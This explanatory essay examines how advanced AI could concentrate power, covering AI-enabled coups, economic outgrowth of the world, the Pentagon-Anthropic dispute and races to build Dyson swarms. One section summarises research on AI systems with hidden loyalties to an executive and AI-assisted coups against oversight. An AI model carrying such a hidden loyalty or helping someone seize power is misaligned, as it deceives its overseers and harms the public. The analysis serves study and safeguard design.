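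Observers disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese AI models is growing. The Decoder reports that an American government testing centre rated China's DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and thought China was falling further behind. Independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap. In November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

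*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. This doesn't contradict the other figures, because a model can score 3% lower on a test and still be months behind. Months are the more useful measure here. In an economy that doubled every year, seven months of growth would multiply output by only 1.5. At Kokotajlo's hundredfold pace, seven months would equal nearly 60 years of ordinary progress.

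The country with the best AI might not have the fastest-growing industry. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that authoritarian governments may be able to reinvest more of what their countries produce and to ignore environmental rules. China could therefore lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race, as long as it didn't start the industrial race too far behind.

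American policy in 2026 has both encouraged and restricted the spread of AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January, asks whether AI will separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did, and says the administration wants global dominance "through technology exports". Selling AI to the world may earn money and influence, but it also encourages the diffusion that Davidson says a country would have to prevent. Meanwhile, Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Binder notes that it also briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release, because the model was so good at hacking. The government can evidently act quickly when it sees a security threat, but blocking trade with most of the world for years would be a much bigger undertaking.

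### The precedent it would set

Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Members of an alliance could have the same worry about each other.

Davidson thinks the objection fails in two important cases. A single country can use its government to stop half of its own economy from breaking away. An alliance might also hold together because of a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that would give no smaller group within it a reason to turn on the rest. (He also suggests that members might use AI to make binding promises, or might simply take the risk.)

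The argument about governments is stronger than the one about ideology. China and the Soviet Union were both Communist and had a common enemy, but they were fighting on their border by 1969. An alliance with 50.5% of world output would be especially fragile, because any member could threaten to leave and end its majority.

### Could a single company do it?

A company would be better coordinated than a country and could more easily refuse trades that helped its rivals. According to Davidson, it would first need to gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Because AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all of the world's intellectual labour. It would then need to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined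 before a competitor caught up.

The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, which Davidson estimates as four times a year's world output of $100 trillion. No company could buy that much. He supposes, generously, that it acquires $1 trillion of machines that can build more machines, and then has nine months before it loses its monopoly. If the machines double every month, it ends up with

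$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

which is more than everyone else has. But the result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. The calculation also assumes that everyone else's capital barely grows. If other countries could double theirs once a year, they would have about $670 trillion by the end.

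Davidson considers this plausible but unlikely. The company would need a monopoly and extraordinarily fast machines, and its government would have strong security reasons to intervene before the company gained so much industrial power. The company would also need help from existing manufacturers. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months and work with a competitor.

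Davidson later decided that he had been too pessimistic about how fast the machines could double. The relevant rate is the one after the intelligence explosion has run its course, when the company's AI would be far better than the first AGI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. He came to think that a realistic attempt might start with $250 billion of machines, a lead of about six months and a doubling time of about one month. At a steady monthly rate, this produces only $16 trillion of machines. To succeed, the company would need the doublings to become much faster along the way, and Davidson said he would still bet against it.

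### From wealth to control

A country that produced most of the world's goods might still be unable to rule it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, objected to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic lead would also bring a technological lead, which might at some point let the country disable its rivals' weapons. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean being 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance.

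If they are right, the economic route only postpones the problem of nuclear deterrence until the leader is much stronger, and rivals who understood this would have a reason to act early. The leader could dominate countries without nuclear weapons much sooner, by deciding who could buy its AI and machines.

An economic lead might also be temporary. Once the leader reached the limits of what technology can do, its growth would slow and others could catch up, unless it had already used its lead to claim most of the resources in space.

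The growth that made a country dominant could also make its rulers less dependent on their own people. Binder argues that governments have had to be accountable partly because they need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. Rulers who didn't need the public's money or consent could also more easily keep technology from spreading, because they could order companies to stop selling abroad. Davidson thinks one of the likelier ways for a country to outgrow the world is for a small group that wants to dominate everyone else to seize power there first.

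## A small group seizing power inside the leading country

Anyone who seized power in the country that led the world in AI would also take over its lead. The country could have gained that lead as a democracy, with laws against everything its new rulers planned to do. Coups have so far needed the help of many people, but AI might do their work instead.

### Why plotters need other people

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. About half the attempts failed. Singh argues that neither firepower nor political support within the army explains which ones succeeded. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most officers told him their own politics had little to do with the side they took; they wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

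Each officer therefore has to guess what the others will do, which game theorists call a coordination game. The plotters try to convince senior officers that most of the army has already joined them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

A simple model shows how expectations and loyalty work together. Suppose an officer who backs the losing side suffers a cost of 1, and joining a coup also costs him c in conscience, whoever wins. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining it costs him (1 − p) + c on average and staying loyal costs him p. He joins if

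p > (1 + c)/2.

An officer with no scruples (c = 0) joins once he thinks the coup is more likely to succeed than fail. If c is 0.4, he has to be 70% sure it will succeed, and if c is 1 or more, he never joins.

Singh's critics think he gives loyalty too little weight. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled what other officers heard and nearly overthrew the government, but loyal mid-level officers arrested them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* finds it odd that Singh uses this case to support his theory, since loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging. The objection is fair, but the model can account for both, because messaging raises p but doesn't work on officers whose c is high enough.

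A plot also has to stay secret. If it needs 100 people and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With five people, it is about 90%. Real plotters choose friends they trust, so the true chances of secrecy are higher in both cases. After a coup, the new rulers still need civil servants to carry out orders and workers who don't strike.

### Three ways AI could replace them

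Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this protection in three ways. All three require AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. No such system existed when the study appeared. Of these fields, AI has since advanced most in hacking. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), cites his company's Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

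First, a leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief as soldiers do, which sounds reasonable, but soldiers can refuse an illegal order. If designers told the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, the robots might obey the president when the two conflicted. Designers would also have to decide what a robot should do if the president and the courts disagreed about the law. During a war or a pandemic, a government might deploy the robots before anyone had settled these questions.

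Second, an AI system could have a hidden loyalty. It would appear to serve the government or the army while serving someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though it could also be an official or a foreign government. In 2025 it would have been very hard to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. Nobody knows whether detection will keep up as models improve, and outsiders checking a company's models may have weaker AI than the company does.

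The third danger is that a few people could have sole access to the strongest AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the ones that are best at hacking or designing weapons. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of copies of an AI that used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. A chief executive or a president could demand unmonitored access to all of them. Few employees would be in a position to refuse, and there might be few employees left once AI did the research.

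The third danger, exclusive access to advanced AI, requires the fewest things to go wrong. AI systems' open or hidden loyalties matter most after governments and armies have given AI important jobs, but exclusive access could help a plotter who still had to win over human officers. He could use the AI to find out which officers were wavering, or to break into their communications and make the coup look as if it had already succeeded.

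### How a president might do it

In one of the study's scenarios, a head of state seizes power without a robot army. He puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, for reasons of national security, and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to write his party's messages and plan its campaigns, and the party wins by landslides. He also uses AI to watch the public and find grounds for prosecuting his opponents. Then he secretly orders a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and declares an emergency. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody is strong enough to stop him.

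The early steps are the most believable. Governments often use their legal powers sparingly because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a president enforce every law against his enemies and few against his friends. Elected leaders have also weakened courts and legislatures without AI. The landslide election wins are more doubtful, because they depend on AI being far more persuasive than human campaigners even when voters know it is working for the president. The last step still needs people, because someone has to lock the doors of the legislature, and police officers would have to choose between the president and the law in full public view.

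Military robots would make that last step much easier. In another scenario, a president with exclusive use of the best hacking systems breaks into the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. He wouldn't need the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. A country could therefore become vulnerable long before it had automated most of its forces.

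### How a company chief might do it

In the scenario where a chief executive seizes power, his company fully automates its own research and then replaces all of its employees. It invents years' worth of technology in months, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make a huge number of tiny drones. The drones attack key military and government officials, and he declares himself acting head of state.

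This company has to grow enormously, but much less than the one Davidson imagined outgrowing the world, because it only has to defeat the forces that can reach the capital in time and then convince everyone else that resistance is pointless. Secrecy would be difficult. A company that had dismissed its whole workforce and was covering the country with factories would attract attention, and the government could send inspectors or cut off its electricity well before it built its first drone. Forethought answers that ordinary robot factories can switch to weapons quickly, so inspectors might find nothing illegal until very late. This is a good reason to inspect what a factory could make as well as what it is making.

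A president seems more likely to seize power than the head of a company, at least while the government can still shut a company down. The president already has legal authority, an army and an excuse for secrecy, which the head of a company would have to acquire or do without.

If either of them succeeded, his control could be firmer than any earlier dictator's. He could replace even the allies who had helped him, and AI might preserve his rule in the ways Finnveden and others have described. If his country was far enough ahead, he might also be able to dominate the rest of the world.

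### Amodei's list of suspects

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), names four tools that someone could use to seize or keep power: fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He ranks the actors he worries about from most to least dangerous.

| Actor | Why Amodei worries | What limits the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | Second only to the United States in AI, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state | Years behind in making advanced chips in quantity |
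| Democracies with leading AI | The tools need so few operators that leaders could get round the usual safeguards | Laws and norms, which are eroding in some countries |
| Other undemocratic states with large data centres | Could seize the data centres and use the AI in them | Can't develop leading models themselves |
| AI companies | Have the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users | No army or legitimacy, and much of what they would need to do is illegal |

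Amodei has a large stake in this because he runs Anthropic, one of the companies in the last row. He wants the United States to stop selling chips to China and to supply AI to its own armed forces, and both policies would suit an American company that competes with Chinese ones and sells to the Pentagon. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to get rules that would hurt its competitors. It also notes that Anthropic works with Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track down migrants.

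However, few chief executives publicly describe their own industry as a possible source of tyranny, as Amodei does. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few AI leaders had gained, "almost by accident". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still finds it curious that AI companies come only fourth on Amodei's list.

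Amodei's order makes more sense as a ranking of who might use AI for total rule than of who might seize power. The Chinese Communist Party already governs China and does not need a coup there. The United States leads in AI, so those who might seize power from within the leading country are its own leaders, whom Amodei ranks second, and the heads of its AI companies, whom he ranks fourth.

### Who controls an AI company

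Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and its filings show how few people can control a leading laboratory. The company has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amodei and six other founders jointly own a single share of another class, which carries 50.1% of the vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

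Despite the founders' majority, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders have left.

Seven people are harder to corrupt than one, and at Meta one person, Mark Zuckerberg, has about 60% of the votes, according to Webull. Employees also matter under Anthropic's arrangement, which is a real check for as long as the company needs them. But none of these rules deals directly with the danger in the company scenario, because shareholders and directors could act against a chief executive who secretly misused the company's AI only if they found out. Amodei himself doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders from things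 like fraud, can cope with powerful AI. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to build military hardware privately or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accounting for it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 a dispute broke out over the tools that Amodei lists. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. The company barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require "any lawful use" in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree, and Anthropic refused. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates are from a court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic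 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The department had used two separate laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged the two actions in different courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as Fortune (2026) reports. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, saying the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a security risk. The industry association CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk.

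The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor. One democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a government but not a supplier. Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic might sabotage military systems, but an Anthropic executive testified that the company had no remote access to Claude on the classified network and could not switch it off.

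The weakness of "any lawful use" is that the law was not written with AI in mind. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out who was loyal. The government can also buy data about Americans from private companies and analyse it in bulk.

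Nobody has shown that Hegseth wanted Claude in order to keep anyone in power, so the dispute is not evidence of a planned coup. Forethought had recommended using contracts to limit what governments do with AI, partly because a government can't change a contract by itself. The dispute showed a weakness in that protection, because Hegseth could still punish the company that insisted on its terms and look for a supplier that didn't. Such limits would be much stronger if every major AI company had them, or if Congress made them law. The courts remained independent enough to examine the government's reasons, and one ruled against it.

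### Audits and other safeguards

In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments that includes auditing. Auditors could make a secret plot inside a company harder, but only if they have enough access. Forethought says that anyone looking for hidden loyalties in a model needs to see its internal workings and training data, and ideally the code and records of how the company built it. An audit of written procedures would find very little. Company audits also would not protect against a president who misuses AI that his own government controls.

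The study proposes many other safeguards, most of which fall into a few groups:

- **Rules for AI systems.** They should obey the law, refuse to help with a coup, and refuse to help anyone tamper with other AI systems.
- **Divided control of weapons.** No one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and the armed forces should buy from several independent developers.
- **Security against insiders.** Controls on access should apply to the chief executive as well as to junior staff.
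- **Shared access and information.** Legislators from all major parties, auditors and many employees should know what the best systems can do, and several groups should be able to use them.

Amodei would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and give a court or legal panel an "off switch" for them. He wants anyone facing government action to have AI at least as capable as the government's. People whom officials had singled out for prosecution could then defend themselves properly.

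Forethought concedes that a leader who can seize power could also remove many of the safeguards. Its best reply is that many would-be dictators are opportunists, who would take power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling protections first. Each removal would also warn other people. This argument is persuasive for a company chief who unexpectedly finds he has unsupervised control of the world's strongest AI, but less so for a determined president with a loyal party, since many elected leaders have removed checks on their power one at a time.

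### Would rivals, judges and soldiers be enough?

The United States has several leading AI companies, and each has good reason to expose a rival's plot. They can also test one another's systems, which nobody could do if the government merged them into one project. Forethought therefore opposes a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. It accepts, though, that a single project might be more secure against foreign spies and under less pressure to hurry.

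Competition among AI companies protects people from a company better than from a president, who has authority over all of them. It also works only while the companies have similar capabilities. If one company's AI began to improve itself quickly, its rivals might no longer understand its systems well enough to check them. Mowshowitz doubts that AI systems would balance one another as people do. Unlike copies of the same model, people can be in only one place, find it hard to coordinate, and eventually die.

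People still staff the courts, the police and the armed forces, which is the best reason to think that an AI-enabled coup in the United States is not imminent. A plotter with excellent AI advice would still face Singh's problem of convincing thousands of officers, most of whom would find a coup repugnant. But this protection lasts only until the government automates those jobs, and military competition will push it to do so. The best measure of the risk is how much force a handful of people could use without anyone else's consent.

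Some of the safeguards could themselves help someone take control. If a court had an off switch for autonomous weapons, anyone who captured or hacked it could disarm the country during an invasion or a coup. Suppose five officials hold keys to the switch. If one key is enough, a single traitor could shut down the army, but if all five are required, a president needs only one ally among them to keep the weapons running. Requiring three keys is much safer, unless the president appoints all five officials, because three of them would have to be corrupt to misuse the switch or block its use.

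Training AI to refuse illegal orders raises a similar problem, because somebody has to decide how the machines will interpret the law. If a company decides, it gains a veto over the army, which is roughly what the Pentagon said it would not accept from Anthropic. If the president's lawyers decide, the rule may not restrain him. A government that can block dangerous models could also use that power against a company whose politics it disliked, and Amodei's proposal for it includes protections against political favouritism. It would help to publish the rules the machines follow and let courts and opposition parties test the machines against them, but those tests would have to happen before the army depended on the machines.

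## Seizing the solar system's energy and materials

A country that outgrew the rest of the world, or a group that seized control of it, might still lose its lead once its technology stopped improving. Claiming most of the solar system first could prevent this, because rivals who caught up would have little energy or material left.

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of that. Humanity used far less than the Earth intercepts, 18.35 terawatts in 2019, according to Project Dyson (2026), a group that studies how to build solar collectors around the Sun. Anyone who captured a millionth of the Sun's output would have about 20 million times as much power as humanity used in 2019.

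Davidson's Forethought study of whether one country could outgrow the world describes how space could preserve an existing lead. If a country's technology gave it 90% of world output, and it took 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, it would still have nine times as many resources as all other countries combined even if they later learned everything it knew.

Expanding into space could also make one country dominant when none was before. That would require a winner-takes-all contest, in which a country with 60% of world output could end up with more than 90% of the solar system. Without such a contest, it would presumably get about 60%, especially since other countries would see the danger and resist. Davidson thinks a winner-takes-all contest is plausible but does not try to settle the question.

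### A race to surround the Sun

Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, argues that there is a serious possibility of a winner-takes-all contest, in which a single actor could take control of humanity's long-term future by dominating the Earth, then the Sun, then the galaxy. If nobody dominates the Earth, the contest moves to the Sun, and if nobody wins there, to the stars. He guesses that the outcome is about 70% determined on Earth and 30% around the Sun, with almost nothing left to decide later.

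He gives the galaxy so little weight because interstellar travel takes a lot of energy. Someone who sent a spacecraft straight to the nearest star would struggle to get it there in under a century. A rival who first captured the Sun's energy could send faster craft to thousands of stars, and might stop anyone else from leaving the solar system.

The way to capture that energy is a Dyson swarm, a multitude of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who originally described a shell around the Sun, two or three metres thick and made from the material of Jupiter. He soon clarified that a solid shell was mechanically impossible and that he meant separate objects in orbit. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) points out that a swarm can start producing energy long before it is complete, and that some of this energy can go into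 making more collectors.

Stone bases his case for a first-mover advantage on this feedback. Self-replicating machines would mine asteroids, turn the material into solar collectors, and use the power to mine more. By his calculation, a first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five. If the first mover started with $500 million of equipment, a rival who began four years later would need $40 billion to catch up.

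In the scenario Stone worries about most, one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining, build solar panels to power their own operations, and then use the panels to expand, with a lead of about five years over everyone else. He thinks there is roughly a 20% chance that someone could hide the purpose of such a project, and even then not for long. He also doubts that several owners could share the Sun peacefully, because collectors closer to it would shade the others.

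### Taking Mercury apart in 31 years

Stone's figures come from his own unpublished version of a model in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Armstrong and Sandberg were studying why we see no aliens, not tyranny, and set out to show that an advanced civilisation could easily spread between galaxies. They calculated that launching small probes to every galaxy within reach would take no more than about six hours of the Sun's output, and then had to explain how anyone could collect that much energy.

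Their answer was to dismantle Mercury. They assumed that machines could do all the work, and made five more specific assumptions:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes useful energy.
- A tenth of that energy goes into lifting material off the planet.
- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
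- Turning it into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first panels would supply

1,000,000 m² × 9,000 W/m² × 1/3 = 3 gigawatts.

A tenth of this power could lift about 33 kg of rock a second. Half of the rock is usable and each square metre of collector needs 3.9 kg, so this would make roughly four square metres of collector a second, or about 670 square kilometres in five years. Those collectors would then power the mining of far more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that Mercury would be completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days.

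The finished swarm would be 4.2 × 10¹⁶ times as large as the original panels, or about 55 doublings. If five more years are allowed for processing the last of the material, the collectors double every eight months on average. Stone has described the five-year processing time as essentially the doubling time, but 55 doublings at that rate would take about 275 years. An eight-month doubling time also explains why "most" of the mining takes place in the last four years, as Armstrong and Sandberg say. Stone puts the share at 99%, and six doublings in four years would give 98%.

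Stone is also wrong that 0.1% of a complete swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth. That share of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, about 20 billion times what people use, or 7 billion times if the collectors are one-third efficient. If he meant the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the multiple is only about 2 million. His argument holds either way, because even the lower figure would far exceed the energy use of any economy on this planet.

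The model's biggest physical weakness is heat. Lifting all of Mercury into space takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and doing most of it in four years requires about 1.4 × 10²² watts. If a tenth of that power stayed on the surface as waste heat, the planet would have to reach about 4,000 °C to radiate it away, and iron boils below 3,000 °C. The last few doublings would therefore have to be much slower. Asteroids are easier to cool because they have more surface for their mass, but all those in the main belt together have less than 1% of Mercury's mass. A swarm made from them would have to be smaller or use much thinner collectors.

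These limits affect how quickly someone could capture all of the Sun's energy, but nobody would need all of it to dominate the Earth. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, after roughly a decade the swarm would produce more power than humanity uses now.

### How much a head start is worth

On the question Davidson left open, the model suggests that the contest is winner-takes-all only if the leader is several years ahead. Suppose two projects start with equal equipment, both double every eight months, and both draw on the same material until it runs out. If one starts eight months earlier, it stays twice as large as the other and ends up with two-thirds of the material. A one-year lead gives it about 74%. With a four-year lead, which Stone calculates would make it 80 times as large, it gets 80/81, or almost 99%.

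Many of Stone's readers doubted that anyone would get so far ahead. One argued that if machines could replicate themselves in space, they could also do so on Earth, and everyone who had them would be racing to expand. A year would matter so much that no government would wait that long to start. Stone replied that a weaker country could overtake the leader by putting its effort into space while others were still competing on Earth. This might work if the leader failed to notice. But catching up after four years would cost $40 billion, which a great power could afford, if it had enough rockets, given that the world's governments spend about $70 billion a year on space, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*. After eight years, the same calculation puts the cost at $3.2 trillion, and it might be too late.

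Another reader compared today's work on space mining to a medieval blacksmith's shop, and a self-replicating factory in deep space to a modern car-battery plant. Closing that gap quickly would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme, and such an effort would be hard to keep secret. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) also describes a fully robotic factory of this kind as beyond current technology, and suggests that it might come only in the very distant future. It proposes factories that astronauts would supervise, and puts the cost of colonising the solar system at $500 billion or more, a thousand times the starting budget in Stone's example. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves expected self-replicating machines only in "the next few millennia".

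Advanced AI could greatly shorten the time needed to capture the solar system's energy and materials. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Denain and Ho (2026) quote this forecast in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* and urge people to think harder about what building a Dyson sphere would take. They have a point, because better designs do not remove the need to launch equipment, test it in space and wait for it to cross the solar system. Stone expects construction to begin between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years, but calls this a subjective opinion.

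Davidson raised a different objection, that growth on Earth might decide which bloc dominated before anyone built a swarm. The Earth intercepts almost 10,000 times as much power from the sun as people use, which leaves a lot of room for growth. By his growth formula, a bloc that started with 51% of world output would produce about 400 times as much as the rest of the world once its own output had grown 10,000-fold. But that much growth would require covering much of the planet with solar panels. After a more realistic hundredfold increase, the bloc's lead would still be modest, and the competition for space could decide which bloc dominated.

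Controlling energy in space also would not by itself give someone power over people on Earth. Stone says he is unsure how a swarm's owner would use it against a rival, though he mentions lasers and missiles. Until the swarm could defend itself and its owners, the owners would be within reach of other countries' police and nuclear weapons. A company that tried this would need its own government to take part or to misunderstand what it was doing.

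Project Dyson's *How Long Does a Dyson Swarm Last?* (2026) reports a calculation by the astronomer Brian Lacki that, without active control, a Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would grind itself to dust in 41,000 years. Machines that kept the collectors apart and replaced broken ones could prevent this. A regime that relied on the swarm would therefore have to keep those machines working and under its control, as it would with machines on Earth.

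### Could debris trap everyone else on Earth?

If the leader could keep its rivals from leaving the planet, it would not have to outpace them. It might do this by filling low orbit with debris after its own equipment had passed through. *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Fin Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) examines this possibility, along with the risk that debris could build up by accident. Each collision in orbit creates fragments that can hit other objects, so above a certain density collisions could multiply by themselves, a process known as Kessler syndrome.

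For a rocket leaving the Earth, the expected number of fatal collisions is

C = n × σ × v × T,

where n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, v is their speed relative to the rocket, and T is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e⁻ᶜ. Moorhouse takes an area of 100 square metres and a crossing time of about eight minutes. A satellite spends years among the fragments, so debris that would soon destroy it might hardly affect a passing rocket.

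| Debris in low orbit | Expected fatal collisions per launch | Chance of losing the rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0000005 | 1 in 2 million |
| After a runaway cascade (pessimistic) | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| The same with 50 times the mass in orbit | 0.25 | 22% |

Even in the last case, a space programme would need to launch only about 28% more rockets to get the same number through. The estimates are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor before an accidental cascade trapped anyone.

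Deliberately adding debris could make launches much less likely to succeed, because a rocket's chance of getting through falls exponentially as the expected number of collisions rises. With 100 expected collisions per launch, practically no unprotected rocket would get through. Moorhouse's formula gives the mass of debris required as 5.8 × 10⁸ kg, or 580,000 tonnes. He mistakenly converts this to 58,000 tons, so his estimates of the cost and the number of launches are also ten times too low. The correct figure is about 200 times the mass that the whole world put into orbit in 2025. He adds that the real requirement might be 10 to 1,000 times higher still, because his assumptions favour the blockader.

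Forethought gives several other reasons to expect a blockade by debris to fail. Other countries would notice so many launches and could attack the launch sites or rush to launch their own spacecraft. The debris would keep falling back to Earth, so whoever imposed the blockade would have to keep replacing it. Shielding would also help more than extra debris would hurt. If shields stopped 99% of the fragments that would otherwise destroy a rocket, the expected number of destructive collisions per launch would fall from 100 to one, and 37% of launches would succeed. The International Space Station already uses a thin outer layer that breaks up small fragments before they reach the wall behind it.

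A country that could carry out such a blockade against everyone else's opposition might be strong enough to dominate the Earth directly. Debris is a more realistic danger to satellites, including those that warn of missile attacks and verify arms control agreements. Losing them could make a nuclear war more likely. Moorhouse did not study shooting down rockets with weapons, which he thinks could be far more effective. The orbital interceptors planned for missile defence would suit that kind of blockade better than any amount of debris.

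### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allows all states to explore and use space, with free access to every part of celestial bodies. It forbids any country to appropriate space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon, but not conventional weapons in orbit.

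The Outer Space Treaty does not say who owns material removed from an asteroid. A 2015 American law lets citizens and companies own what they extract, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States launched in 2020 and dozens of countries have signed, also hold that extracting resources is not in itself the national appropriation that the treaty bans. China and Russia have their own framework for exploring the Moon. The Moon Agreement of 1979 set stricter rules, but the main space powers did not join it. 80,000 Hours describes a United Nations working group on space resources as slow-moving.

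Stone concludes that it is currently legal to take over the solar system with a Dyson swarm. Each step has a precedent, since American and Japanese probes have brought back asteroid samples, which their governments kept, and many spacecraft use solar power. But a swarm that captured nearly all the Sun's light would leave almost none for other countries. They could reasonably call this appropriation "by means of use" and say it violated their right of free access. No court has had to decide how much use amounts to appropriation.

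A clearer rule would help mainly by giving other countries an agreed point at which to object while the swarm was still small. The treaty has no police force, and a country can withdraw with a year's notice. Legal action would do little to deter a government that was about to control the Sun's energy.

### Does settling space favour despotism?

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expanding into space would encourage tyranny and war even if many groups took part. In a review, Bowen quotes his charge that visions of a human future in space "discount the potential for violence and totalitarianism". Deudney supports scientific missions, defence against asteroids and satellites that monitor treaties, but he wants humanity to give up colonies, space mining and large structures in space for at least the next few centuries.

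In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford (2022) summarizes Deudney's argument about despotism before replying to it. Deudney expects space colonies to be unfree because people who can't survive outside would depend on whoever controls the air, water and power, and would have nowhere to flee. He also expects colonies to make the Earth less free. A world government with no outside enemies would not need to build up its military power, but independent colonies could threaten the Earth by diverting an asteroid towards it. Fear of them could turn even a democratic world government into a dictatorship. Crawford cites Alexander Hamilton's 1788 warning that nations in constant danger become willing to give up some of their freedom.

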